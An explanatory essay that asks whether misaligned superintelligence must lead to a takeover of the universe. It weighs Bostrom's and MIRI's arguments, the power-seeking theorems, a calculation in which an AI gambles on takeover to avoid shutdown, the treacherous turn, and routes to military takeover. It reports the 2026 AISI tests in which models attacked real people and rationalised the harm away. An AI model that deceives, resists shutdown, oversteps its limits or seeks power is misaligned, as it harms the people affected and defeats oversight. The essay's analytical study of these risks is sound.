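# Does misaligned superintelligence necessarily lead to an AI takeover of the universe?

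## The steps from a misaligned AI to a takeover of the universe

A superintelligence is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task that matters for power. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take control of Earth from humans and then spread through space, using whatever it reached for its own purposes. This argument contains several separate claims, though people often repeat it as if each step followed automatically from the one before. The claims rest on different kinds of evidence, and a person can accept some and reject others.

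### The argument in its strongest form

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in an AI's goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. The AI turns first Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

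The example rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He argues that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. This is his reply to the objection that a mind clever enough to conquer a planet would also see that paperclips are not worth it. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals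 a real training process would produce.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, building better technology and acquiring resources. An AI that cares only about calculating the digits of pi can use more computers and has a reason to avoid anyone who might switch it off. Humans could threaten it, and they are also made of matter it could use. Bostrom expects "many" intelligent agents to pursue these means across a wide range of goals and situations, but he doesn't claim that all agents would do so in all situations. Researchers have since tested how far the pattern holds.

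An AI would expand into space as resources there became easier to obtain. Once it can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself using the material it finds, one successful launch could eventually settle a large part of the universe. Bostrom argues that this would be worth doing even for an AI that cared only about its home planet, because it could use the extra matter to build defences around that planet or computers to plan for it. He describes a sphere of machinery growing at some fraction of the speed of light until cosmic expansion carries everything else out of range. That limit bounds the reachable universe, the part of space that anything launched from Earth could ever get to.

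Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that people might not see the danger coming. A weak AI has good reason to cooperate with its makers, so it performs well in every test, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Resistance then fails if the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) maps the book's premises and lists this power as a separate claim from orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which are theses about an AI's goals and don't show that it would win.

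The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, makes a more confident version of this argument in *The Problem* (2024). It expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. MIRI argues that an AI able to run large projects in the real world would need persistence like that of the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. Such an AI would treat attempts to retrain it or shut it down as obstacles. MIRI also thinks the AI would probably have goals that nobody chose. Engineers use a training algorithm that rewards good behaviour rather than writing a modern AI's goals by hand, so the AI may end up pursuing something that merely accompanied good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which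 selected humans for reproduction but also gave them a taste for junk food.

MIRI gives several reasons why such an AI would wipe out humans. It could use the matter and energy that they live on. It would also have reason to fear that they might build a second superintelligence with different goals, and its industry could make Earth uninhabitable through waste and heat even if it ignored them. MIRI compares the AI's abilities, at a minimum, to those of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which is roughly two hundred years of thought per week. It admits that physical experiments would slow such a nation down, but still expects the contest to resemble a 21st-century army against an 11th-century one. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond with aggressive policies.

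MIRI's figure is for human extinction, and it includes the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence in the first place. MIRI's case hardly depends on what the AI would do with distant galaxies. Bostrom also considers the AI's expansion into space, but he is more guarded about the odds. In Betz's reconstruction, catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome, and Bostrom warns in his 2012 paper that the presence of other powerful agents may qualify his conclusions in ways nobody yet understands. The claim that misalignment inevitably leads to the loss of the whole reachable universe therefore has the scope of Bostrom's account but more confidence than even MIRI expresses.

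### Misalignment, takeover and extinction

Much of the confusion comes from the word "misaligned". The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) finds three ideas of alignment in the machine-learning literature. Some researchers call an AI misaligned whenever its output falls short of what people wanted, as when a chatbot invents a citation. Others apply the word to systems that worsen social trends, such as a recommendation system that does what its owner intends but leaves its users more polarised. People who worry about superintelligence mean an AI that steers the world towards undesirable outcomes, perhaps while hiding its aims, a concern that Jha and colleagues trace to Alan Turing in 1951. These ideas can conflict. For example, reducing a model's invented answers makes it more reliable, but someone worried about takeover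 may object because the model also becomes more competent.

Here, a misaligned AI is one that pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with what humans want. An aligned AI reliably acts for the people or values it is supposed to serve. This definition of misalignment excludes errors such as a chatbot inventing a citation, which pose no risk of a takeover. It also leaves open how much power a misaligned AI seeks or gets. If "misaligned" meant "disposed to seize power", the claim that misaligned AIs try to seize power would be true by definition.

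In an AI takeover, AIs gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated plot. Many AIs with different aims could escape human direction separately, keep fighting and trading with one another, and still collectively end up with all the power. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as a loss of control, but he notes that it makes a later seizure easier. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage it.

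People can permanently lose control and still stay alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this permanent disempowerment and point out that people could still be materially prosperous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, count humanity as having survived if AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. By the definition above, that is still a takeover if it is lasting and people did not want it.

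AI can also cause human extinction without being in charge. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and classifies them by who, if anyone, intended the killing. The candidates include states, institutions and individual people as well as AI itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slower route, in which AI-related damage to economic and political structures builds up until a shock causes irreversible collapse.

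A universal takeover is one that leads to the AI controlling nearly all the resources of the reachable universe. An AI could rule Earth permanently and never launch a probe, so the step from ruling Earth to controlling the universe needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that each step on a path to catastrophe requires a separate argument, and that evidence for one step does not establish the whole path.

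### Five links

To take over the universe, a misaligned superintelligence must first want unlimited power. Instrumental convergence supports this step most strongly for goals that more resources always serve better. A satiable goal, which limited resources can fully or almost fully satisfy, gives an AI less reason to fight for more. Bostrom doubts that this offers much protection. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a different reason to doubt this step, which is that the goal-directedness companies pay for may not be the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe".

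An AI that wants power can take over only if it can defeat humans, which means overcoming or evading the companies, governments and armies that would resist it. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could do this by comparing it to a nation of fast scientists. The comparison does not settle how much an AI could do before it had its own factories and machines.

The AI must also get past other AIs. A world with one dominant power is unipolar, and a world with several powers that cannot eliminate one another is multipolar. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which draws on podcast interviews about AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that no single actor keeps a decisive lead. If so, humans might have aligned AIs at least as strong as the misaligned one. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans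 with aligned AI can copy any strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence. Rival AIs offer less protection if they collude, meaning that they cooperate with one another against the interests of the humans they work for.

A misaligned AI facing strong opponents might prefer to settle for a limited share rather than fight for everything. A universal takeover requires that the AI refuse any such settlement or later overturn it. MIRI expects the AI to refuse, arguing that a party keeps trading only while it gains more from trade than from overpowering the other side, just as humans stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

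Finally, the AI has to expand through the reachable universe. Expansion is attractive because probes take few resources, but Bostrom lists reasons why a ruling AI might leave a technology undeveloped. It might do so to protect its internal stability, for instance, or to keep an earlier promise.

If any of these links breaks, universal takeover does not happen. The consequences for humans vary a great deal.

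| Link that breaks | What happens instead | What it means for humans |
|---|---|---|
| The AI wants unlimited power | An unambitious AI | Often little harm; a disaster if its limited wants include things people need to live |
| It can defeat humans | A failed attempt | Anything from a contained incident to mass death |
| No rival AI stops it | A stronger aligned AI stops it | Good if that AI serves humanity broadly; oppression is possible if it serves a few people |
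| It accepts no settlement | Divided resources | Possibly very good if humans hold a secure share; a takeover if AIs divide everything among themselves |
| It expands through the reachable universe | A takeover confined to Earth | Humans lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives |

A takeover confined to Earth is the clearest disaster, since for humans it may be no better than a takeover of the universe. A failed attempt is harder to judge because it could still kill everyone, for example if an AI released an engineered disease and then lost its power supply. If humans and the AI divided the available resources, humans could do surprisingly well, because there is so much to divide. Bostrom remarked in 2003 that even a tiny share of what a superintelligence could provide would be enough for a very long and very good life. He had a friendly superintelligence in mind, but the same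 reasoning applies to a settlement with an unfriendly one, as long as the settlement lasts.

A catastrophe for humans therefore requires much less than a takeover of the universe does. An AI that had no interest in anything beyond Earth and was willing to bargain with an equal could still take everything people have if nobody was strong enough to make it bargain.

### Three readings of "necessarily"

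The claim that misalignment necessarily leads to universal takeover could mean that takeover follows logically from misalignment, so that a misaligned superintelligence that takes over nothing would be a contradiction in terms. It could also mean that takeover is nearly certain in practice. Some people who say this may mean only that takeover is more likely than not.

The orthogonality thesis supplies a coherent counterexample, which is enough to refute the logical reading. If almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, then a superintelligence could have the final goal of never controlling anything outside the building that houses it. Suppose its developers wanted it to cure diseases and run power grids, and it permanently refuses. The AI is misaligned, because its developers did not intend its goal and the goal conflicts with what they want, but it takes over nothing.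 It would not gather resources to make surer of succeeding, as the AI with 32 paperclips might, because gathering them would violate its goal.

Bostrom's 2012 paper describes another case, which applies even to an AI with unlimited ambition. If competitors have already secured the accessible resources of the cosmos, an AI that arrives later may have nothing left to colonise.

Neither case shows how often takeover would happen. MIRI could accept both and still claim that most of the goals an AI might plausibly end up with are bad for people. Judging whether takeover is nearly certain or merely likely requires evidence about the goals that training produces, how quickly a leading AI pulls ahead, and how strong its opposition is. Near-certainty is also hard to reach over five steps. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

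Most published disagreements are of this practical kind. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* objected that MIRI's conclusion depends on AI capabilities rising very fast, and would have been less critical of the weaker claim that AI looks extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down 209 conclusions about existential risk from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He and LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how soon much greater capabilities will arrive and whether people would get a chance to recover from a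 mistake.

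## Whether a misaligned AI would want unlimited power

The usual reason for expecting a misaligned superintelligence to want unlimited power is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for in 2008. It gives most goal-directed AIs a reason to want some power, but the conclusion that they would want unlimited power requires further assumptions.

### From useful means to unlimited power

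An AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi can always use one more computer, so it has no obvious reason to stop acquiring them. It would eventually come into conflict with humans, who own the computers and can turn it off.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) finds that this kind of argument mixes several claims together. The claim that money or computers would help with a wide range of goals is different from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue them. A catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many agents would seek these things so single-mindedly that humanity would permanently lose power if they succeeded. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,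 fairness and the law. A takeover of the universe requires even more than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since an AI could disempower humanity and stop there.

The argument holds for one kind of agent, the utility maximiser, which gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Katja Grace, who wrote the list of counterarguments published by AI Impacts, accepts that many such agents would quickly take an interest in controlling everything. She imagines one that wants all things to be red and another that wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but either project could fail for lack of energy, so the two agents would probably still come into conflict.

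Grace doubts that real AIs will behave this way. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do, so every real system falls short of it, some much further than others. Systems could range from an ordinary thermostat to one that keeps a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, buying research and founding a mining empire. Most customers would want something in between. Grace thinks a robot could tidy a house reliably using a huge collection of reflexes, without looking for strange new ways to do it. She adds that if maximisers are as dangerous as pessimists believe, they would also cause smaller problems for their owners whenever an instruction was slightly wrong. Companies would then have a commercial reason to avoid them, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

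One reply is that AIs might turn themselves into maximisers. An agent with inconsistent preferences makes choices that are bad by its own standards, so it has a reason to make those preferences consistent. Grace agrees that this creates some pressure towards consistency but doubts that it reliably produces consistent preferences. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a conflict over oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

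Grace's tidying robot is a poor model of a superintelligence, which would have to find new ways to reach its goal when the familiar ones failed, as MIRI's comparison with Stockfish suggests. But persisting at a task is different from seeking unlimited power, and Stockfish plays to win at chess without trying to gain control of a second computer.

### Goals with limits

Even a very persistent AI might have a goal that gives it little use for the rest of the universe. If its goal is satiable, extra resources stop helping once it has enough. If it cares only about a particular place, distant galaxies have no value to it in themselves. Both kinds of AI could still want more resources to guard against failure, like Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. How far they would go depends on how much effort and risk this would involve and how worried they are about failing.

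An AI with short-term goals would also have less reason to seek unlimited power. Grace observes that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to play better chess later. Settling other galaxies would take far too long to help with a goal that matters only this year. Humans seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AIs that do, though Grace acknowledges that long-term goals could emerge from training by accident. Short-term goals don't guarantee safety on Earth, because an AI that cared only about finishing a calculation by Friday could still seize a power station to meet that deadline.

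Some AIs might want a lot of power but refuse to get it by certain means, such as killing, deceiving or disobeying people. Such a rule would prevent a takeover only if it limited the AI's own conduct. An AI that wanted to minimise the total amount of deception in the world, rather than just avoid deceiving anyone itself, would have a reason to control everyone who might lie. The AI must also apply the rule honestly. A rule against harming real people would not restrain an AI that persuaded itself its victims weren't real, and British researchers found a model doing something very like this in 2026.

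Grace's broadest objection is that, for most goals, taking over the universe takes too much effort to be worth trying. She gives the example of wanting some good romance in her life. Controlling the universe would presumably help, but it would be a ridiculous way to go about it. An AI might find world domination easier than she would, but Grace asks whether it would be so much easier that the plan went from "laughably unhelpful" to "obviously always the best move". For an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, it could well be. An AI facing strong opponents would have to weigh what it would lose by fighting them, so how ambitiously it behaves depends partly on how strong they are.

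Grace also points out that much of the standard argument applies to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they seek power, yet people don't generally expect them to wipe out humanity. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, or that they lack the intelligence and unity of purpose to take over. Grace responds that these differences should then be an explicit part of the argument about AI. A superintelligence wouldn't need human staff to agree with it, and it would be far more capable than any company. However, it might not be single-minded, and the case for unlimited ambition depends most on the assumption that it would be.

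### When a satisfied AI would gamble

A calculation shows how much an AI's choice depends on its goal and on how safe it thinks it is. Suppose an AI holds one millionth of all resources and could attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success. If it wins, it gets everything and nobody can threaten it again. If it loses, humans destroy it and its goal fails completely. Let 1 stand for complete achievement of its goal and 0 for complete failure.

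| The AI's goal and situation | Value of staying put | Value of gambling | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good; its share is secure | 0.000001 | 0.5 | Gambles |
| Its present share fully satisfies it and is secure | 1 | 0.5 | Stays put |
| Its present share fully satisfies it, but it faces a 60% chance of shutdown | 0.4 | 0.5 | Gambles |

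The AI that values resources linearly would gamble on a takeover if its chance of success were better than one in a million. Promising to leave it alone achieves very little, because it has almost nothing to lose. The satisfied AI would gain nothing by winning and could lose everything it has, so while its position is secure it would turn down even a 99% chance of victory.

The threat of shutdown changes the satisfied AI's decision without changing its goal. It now has only a 40% chance of keeping what it has, so a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of permanent safety is the better option. In general, a fully satisfied AI attempts a takeover whenever the chance of success is higher than the chance that humans will leave it alone. Fear of interference, whether from humans or another AI, can therefore make even a modest goal dangerous.

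This also limits Bostrom's point about paperclips. An AI that was 99.9% sure of its 32 paperclips would reject any takeover attempt with more than a 0.1% chance of losing them. It might still go ahead if it was certain to win. Satiable goals therefore protect people best while takeover is risky, but may protect them very little from an AI that nobody can resist.

The calculation assumes that shutdown ruins the AI's goal. Developers could try to prevent that, for example by building an AI that wants to do a task well for as long as people want it done. The calculation also leaves out other choices, such as hiding or striking a bargain that makes the AI's share more secure. A satiable AI that seized power out of fear might stop at Earth if nothing beyond it posed a threat. That would avoid a takeover of the universe, but it wouldn't help the people the AI had overpowered.

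### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which reuses much of his 2024 text, goes through their model in detail.

The model describes an agent moving between a finite number of states. Each state gives it some reward, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about later rewards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to do well from there, averaged over the different sets of rewards it might turn out to have:

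Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward from starting in s and following the best possible plan. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible rewards, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a room with two places to stay, and cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the robot prefers the room in the other four. If the room had 99 places, shutdown would be the best outcome in only 1% of the possible assignments.

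Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures available from a large state include a copy of all those available from a small one, allowing for relabelling. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the large state more power as give the small state more power. They also prove that moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be the best choice, provided that no other action leads to either set. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

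Thorstad argues that these results don't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity. In the model, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales or helping people. Avoiding shutdown is also different from disempowering humanity. The gamble above could connect the two, since an AI that expects people to shut it down may see a takeover as its best protection. Thorstad agrees that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown, but the theorems don't show that they would.

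He also questions what it means to count states. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. It can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. Developers would then have an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if a clever agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will want.

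A defender of the theorems could count only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about. The outside world surely contains more of these than a machine counting sheep does. But choosing which differences to count requires assumptions about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need so few.

Thorstad's most important objection is that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. He places a positive value on helping an old lady across the street and a strongly negative value on robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but his upbringing and ability to learn made him unlikely to end up with the swapped values. He thinks training could make such a swap unlikely in a sophisticated AI too.

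The natural response is to consider only goals that training might plausibly produce. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár did this in 2023, in one of the follow-ups that Thorstad lists. They assumed that a trained agent ends up with some goal compatible with the rewards it received, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers only part of the objection, because many goals can fit the same training record and the result depends on how likely training is to produce each one. Experiments are needed to estimate those likelihoods.

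*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, reaches a related conclusion. As Thorstad summarises it, if we assume very little about how designers choose an AI's goals, we can expect only that it will keep its options open, preserve its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that even an AI that likes having options might keep humans around, since a world without them contains fewer agents to interact with.

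These tendencies could still cause trouble. An AI that wants to preserve its goals has a reason to stop people from retraining it, and people are a major source of unpredictability. A defender of instrumental convergence can also reject Gallow's starting point of randomly chosen goals. Companies care what their AIs want, and if they train AIs to finish long and difficult tasks, they may make them persistent in ways that randomly chosen goals would not. That may well be true, but the case for power-seeking then depends on what training does to AIs, which we can't determine from the mathematics alone.

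In his 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that many models of power-seeking describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't. One answer is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an AI could understand morality perfectly well and not care about it. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but wants an argument that real AIs' motivations would be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. In his 2026 paper, he reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. His test shows what a model says when asked directly, but more recent experiments show that it can act very differently while working on a hard task.

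### What current models do

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of any resulting real-world harm.

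In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation without access to the real internet. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and edited it to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Mythos 5 then continued the task while a simulator produced realistic responses to its actions. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

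After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the test. But when it returned to the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. GPT-4o's answer about tumours is therefore only limited reassurance.

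Mythos 5 often justified its behaviour by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid justification that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to establish.

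The behaviour is evidence of misalignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as reliably acting as intended, including respecting limits, and Mythos 5 did not do that. The behaviour also appears to fit the narrower definition in terms of goals, since nobody intended the model to prioritise passing a test over the people it might harm. The test conditions do not fully excuse the behaviour. AISI found that faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

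Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the problem was wider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while two models never did. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which suggests that it would attack more often if attacking were easier. Later Anthropic models attacked very rarely, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so they may not have become better behaved in general. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the responses it was receiving were fabricated.

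These results provide much less evidence about unlimited ambition. Mythos 5 had the limited task of retrieving a protected piece of data, and it used fake accounts and malicious code for that purpose. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. When the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to include an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. An AI determined to gain as much power as possible would have little reason to obey, unless it was hiding its aims. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also lists the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among recent cases in which developers or testers had asked AI systems only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

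The experiments can't rule out larger ambitions. They rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal their real motives. An AI with long-term plans might also work hard at an assigned task to avoid suspicion. Better evidence would come from watching what an AI does after it finishes its task, when it could gain more resources or influence but no instruction gives it a reason to.

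## Whether it could defeat human institutions

An AI that wanted unlimited power would have to take it from people, who currently run the world's governments, armies, factories and power stations. If no other AI helped them, a misaligned superintelligence might defeat them in a sudden attack, after improving too quickly for them to prepare. Or it might win gradually, by doing more and more of their work until they could no longer manage without it.

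### A sudden jump or a slow handover

A sudden takeover could begin inside an AI company. If AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement can speed up the next. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a company with a lead of a few months could then develop an AI that ordinary human institutions had no adequate defence against. If the company kept this AI to itself, the company might quickly develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra is worried here mainly about the people who run the company, but if they had failed to align the AI, it could develop the weapons for its own purposes.

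The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the gradual route in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He imagines a world where AI systems design and run factories and data centres, write most code, make most financial trades and would fight any war. Few humans understand how this works in detail. People train the AIs to get good results because they can't judge the individual decisions, and they leave most of the monitoring to other AIs. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed. He expects this to be true even in a future that goes well, where people hand over so much only once they are confident that the AIs won't turn on them. He guessed that in 2023 people would still have been fine if every deep-learning system had rebelled at once.

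People might hand this much work over to AI because they feel they have no choice. Cotra compares them to police officers who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Once AI can find flaws in important software, developers need AI to fix them in time, and an army that faces an enemy's AI needs AI of its own. She expects every country's military to come to depend on it entirely.

The two routes can also combine. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra imagines rogue AI agents gradually taking control of an AI company's operations and the development of its future systems. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents could seize "hard power", meaning physical force. The researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman have described their own versions of this scenario.

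### Why armies are hard to take over

Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes rogue AI agents seriously but doubts that they will go from hacking companies to overthrowing governments. Steckler used to command a US attack helicopter unit. He thinks an AI could gain hard power by taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting armed forces to stand down. To make them stand down, it might deceive or threaten their leaders, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as America's nuclear weapons, that fighting back seemed too risky.

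Existing weapons are mostly out of an AI's reach. The US military has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is guarded, needs a human crew and isn't connected to the internet. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of that equipment, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The "AI-enabled" drones now in service usually have human pilots and run on software for narrow tasks rather than general-purpose models, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

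The military would have to replace much of this equipment before an AI could take control, and the military replaces equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler therefore rejects the common assumption that competition with other countries will suddenly make the US military irreversibly dependent on AI.

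An AI that built its own weapons would not have to wait for the military to modernise, but it would need factories. It could build automated ones, take over existing ones, or persuade people to do the manufacturing. Steckler expects physical bottlenecks to take a long time to overcome and thinks people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime. Fast thinking helps less with manufacturing than with research. An AI might design a drone in minutes and then wait months for machine tools and electricity. MIRI's imaginary nation of brilliant scientists would have the same problem, because it would start without land or industry.

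Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might get past any one of these obstacles, but he thinks it unlikely that all the conditions it needs would be met. This reasoning works well when every condition is necessary, as when an AI building its own weapons needs materials, a factory and enough time before anyone notices. But the three ways of gaining hard power are alternatives, and the AI can choose the easiest. If each had an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 27%. That assumes the AI gets to try all three, and people might shut it down after the first failure.

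### What a patient AI gains by waiting

Steckler's obstacles mostly concern how armies and factories work now. A misaligned AI could cooperate for years while people removed those obstacles, and attack only when it was likely to win.

Waiting would help most with weapons that need human crews. If Cotra is right about military competition, armies will gradually replace those weapons with ones that AI can operate. Newsweek's *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) describes how heavily armies already depend on software that private companies control. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins, 2026) gives an example. In February the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October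 the Pentagon was reportedly still struggling to remove Anthropic's Claude from systems that its missions depended on. Depending on AI software is a long way from having an AI command weapons, but the Pentagon responded by making deals with other AI companies rather than learning to do without AI.

Slow procurement delays dependence on AI but doesn't prevent it, just as the cavalry eventually gave up its horses. A delay of decades would be very valuable if people used it to learn how to align or control AI. However, slow procurement also makes mistakes harder to undo. The trouble with removing Claude suggests that an army that took 20 years to install an AI throughout its equipment might be unable to remove it quickly.

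Waiting would also make production easier. Companies have commercial reasons to automate their factories, so the AI might not need to build anything. It could run a factory on its owner's behalf without attracting the attention that secretly building a weapons factory would. To do without human workers altogether, though, it would need to control a whole chain of mines, chip plants, power stations and repair shops, because a few automated factories would still depend on the people who supply them.

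Armed forces might also become easier to talk out of fighting. In Christiano's scenario, people rely on AI to tell them what is happening and advise them on strategy. Such an AI could mislead generals about an attack instead of threatening them. But as Steckler points out, a stand-down works only if lower-ranking soldiers obey the order.

But waiting is risky for the AI, because its developers might discover its real goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. Companies now release new models every few months, so an AI that planned to wait 20 years would have to make sure that many generations of successors shared its goals. The rogue agents in Cotra's scenario solve this problem by controlling how the company develops future systems. An AI that couldn't do this might expect to lose everything by waiting, which would give it a reason to attack early even with poor odds.

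Steckler makes a strong case that no AI could seize military power within the next few years by hacking alone. His case is weaker against the possibility that armies gradually hand control to AI. Most weapons currently need human operators. If that changes, people will stay in control only if armies choose to keep them there, and the competition Cotra describes would give armies a reason not to.

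### Whether failed attempts would warn people

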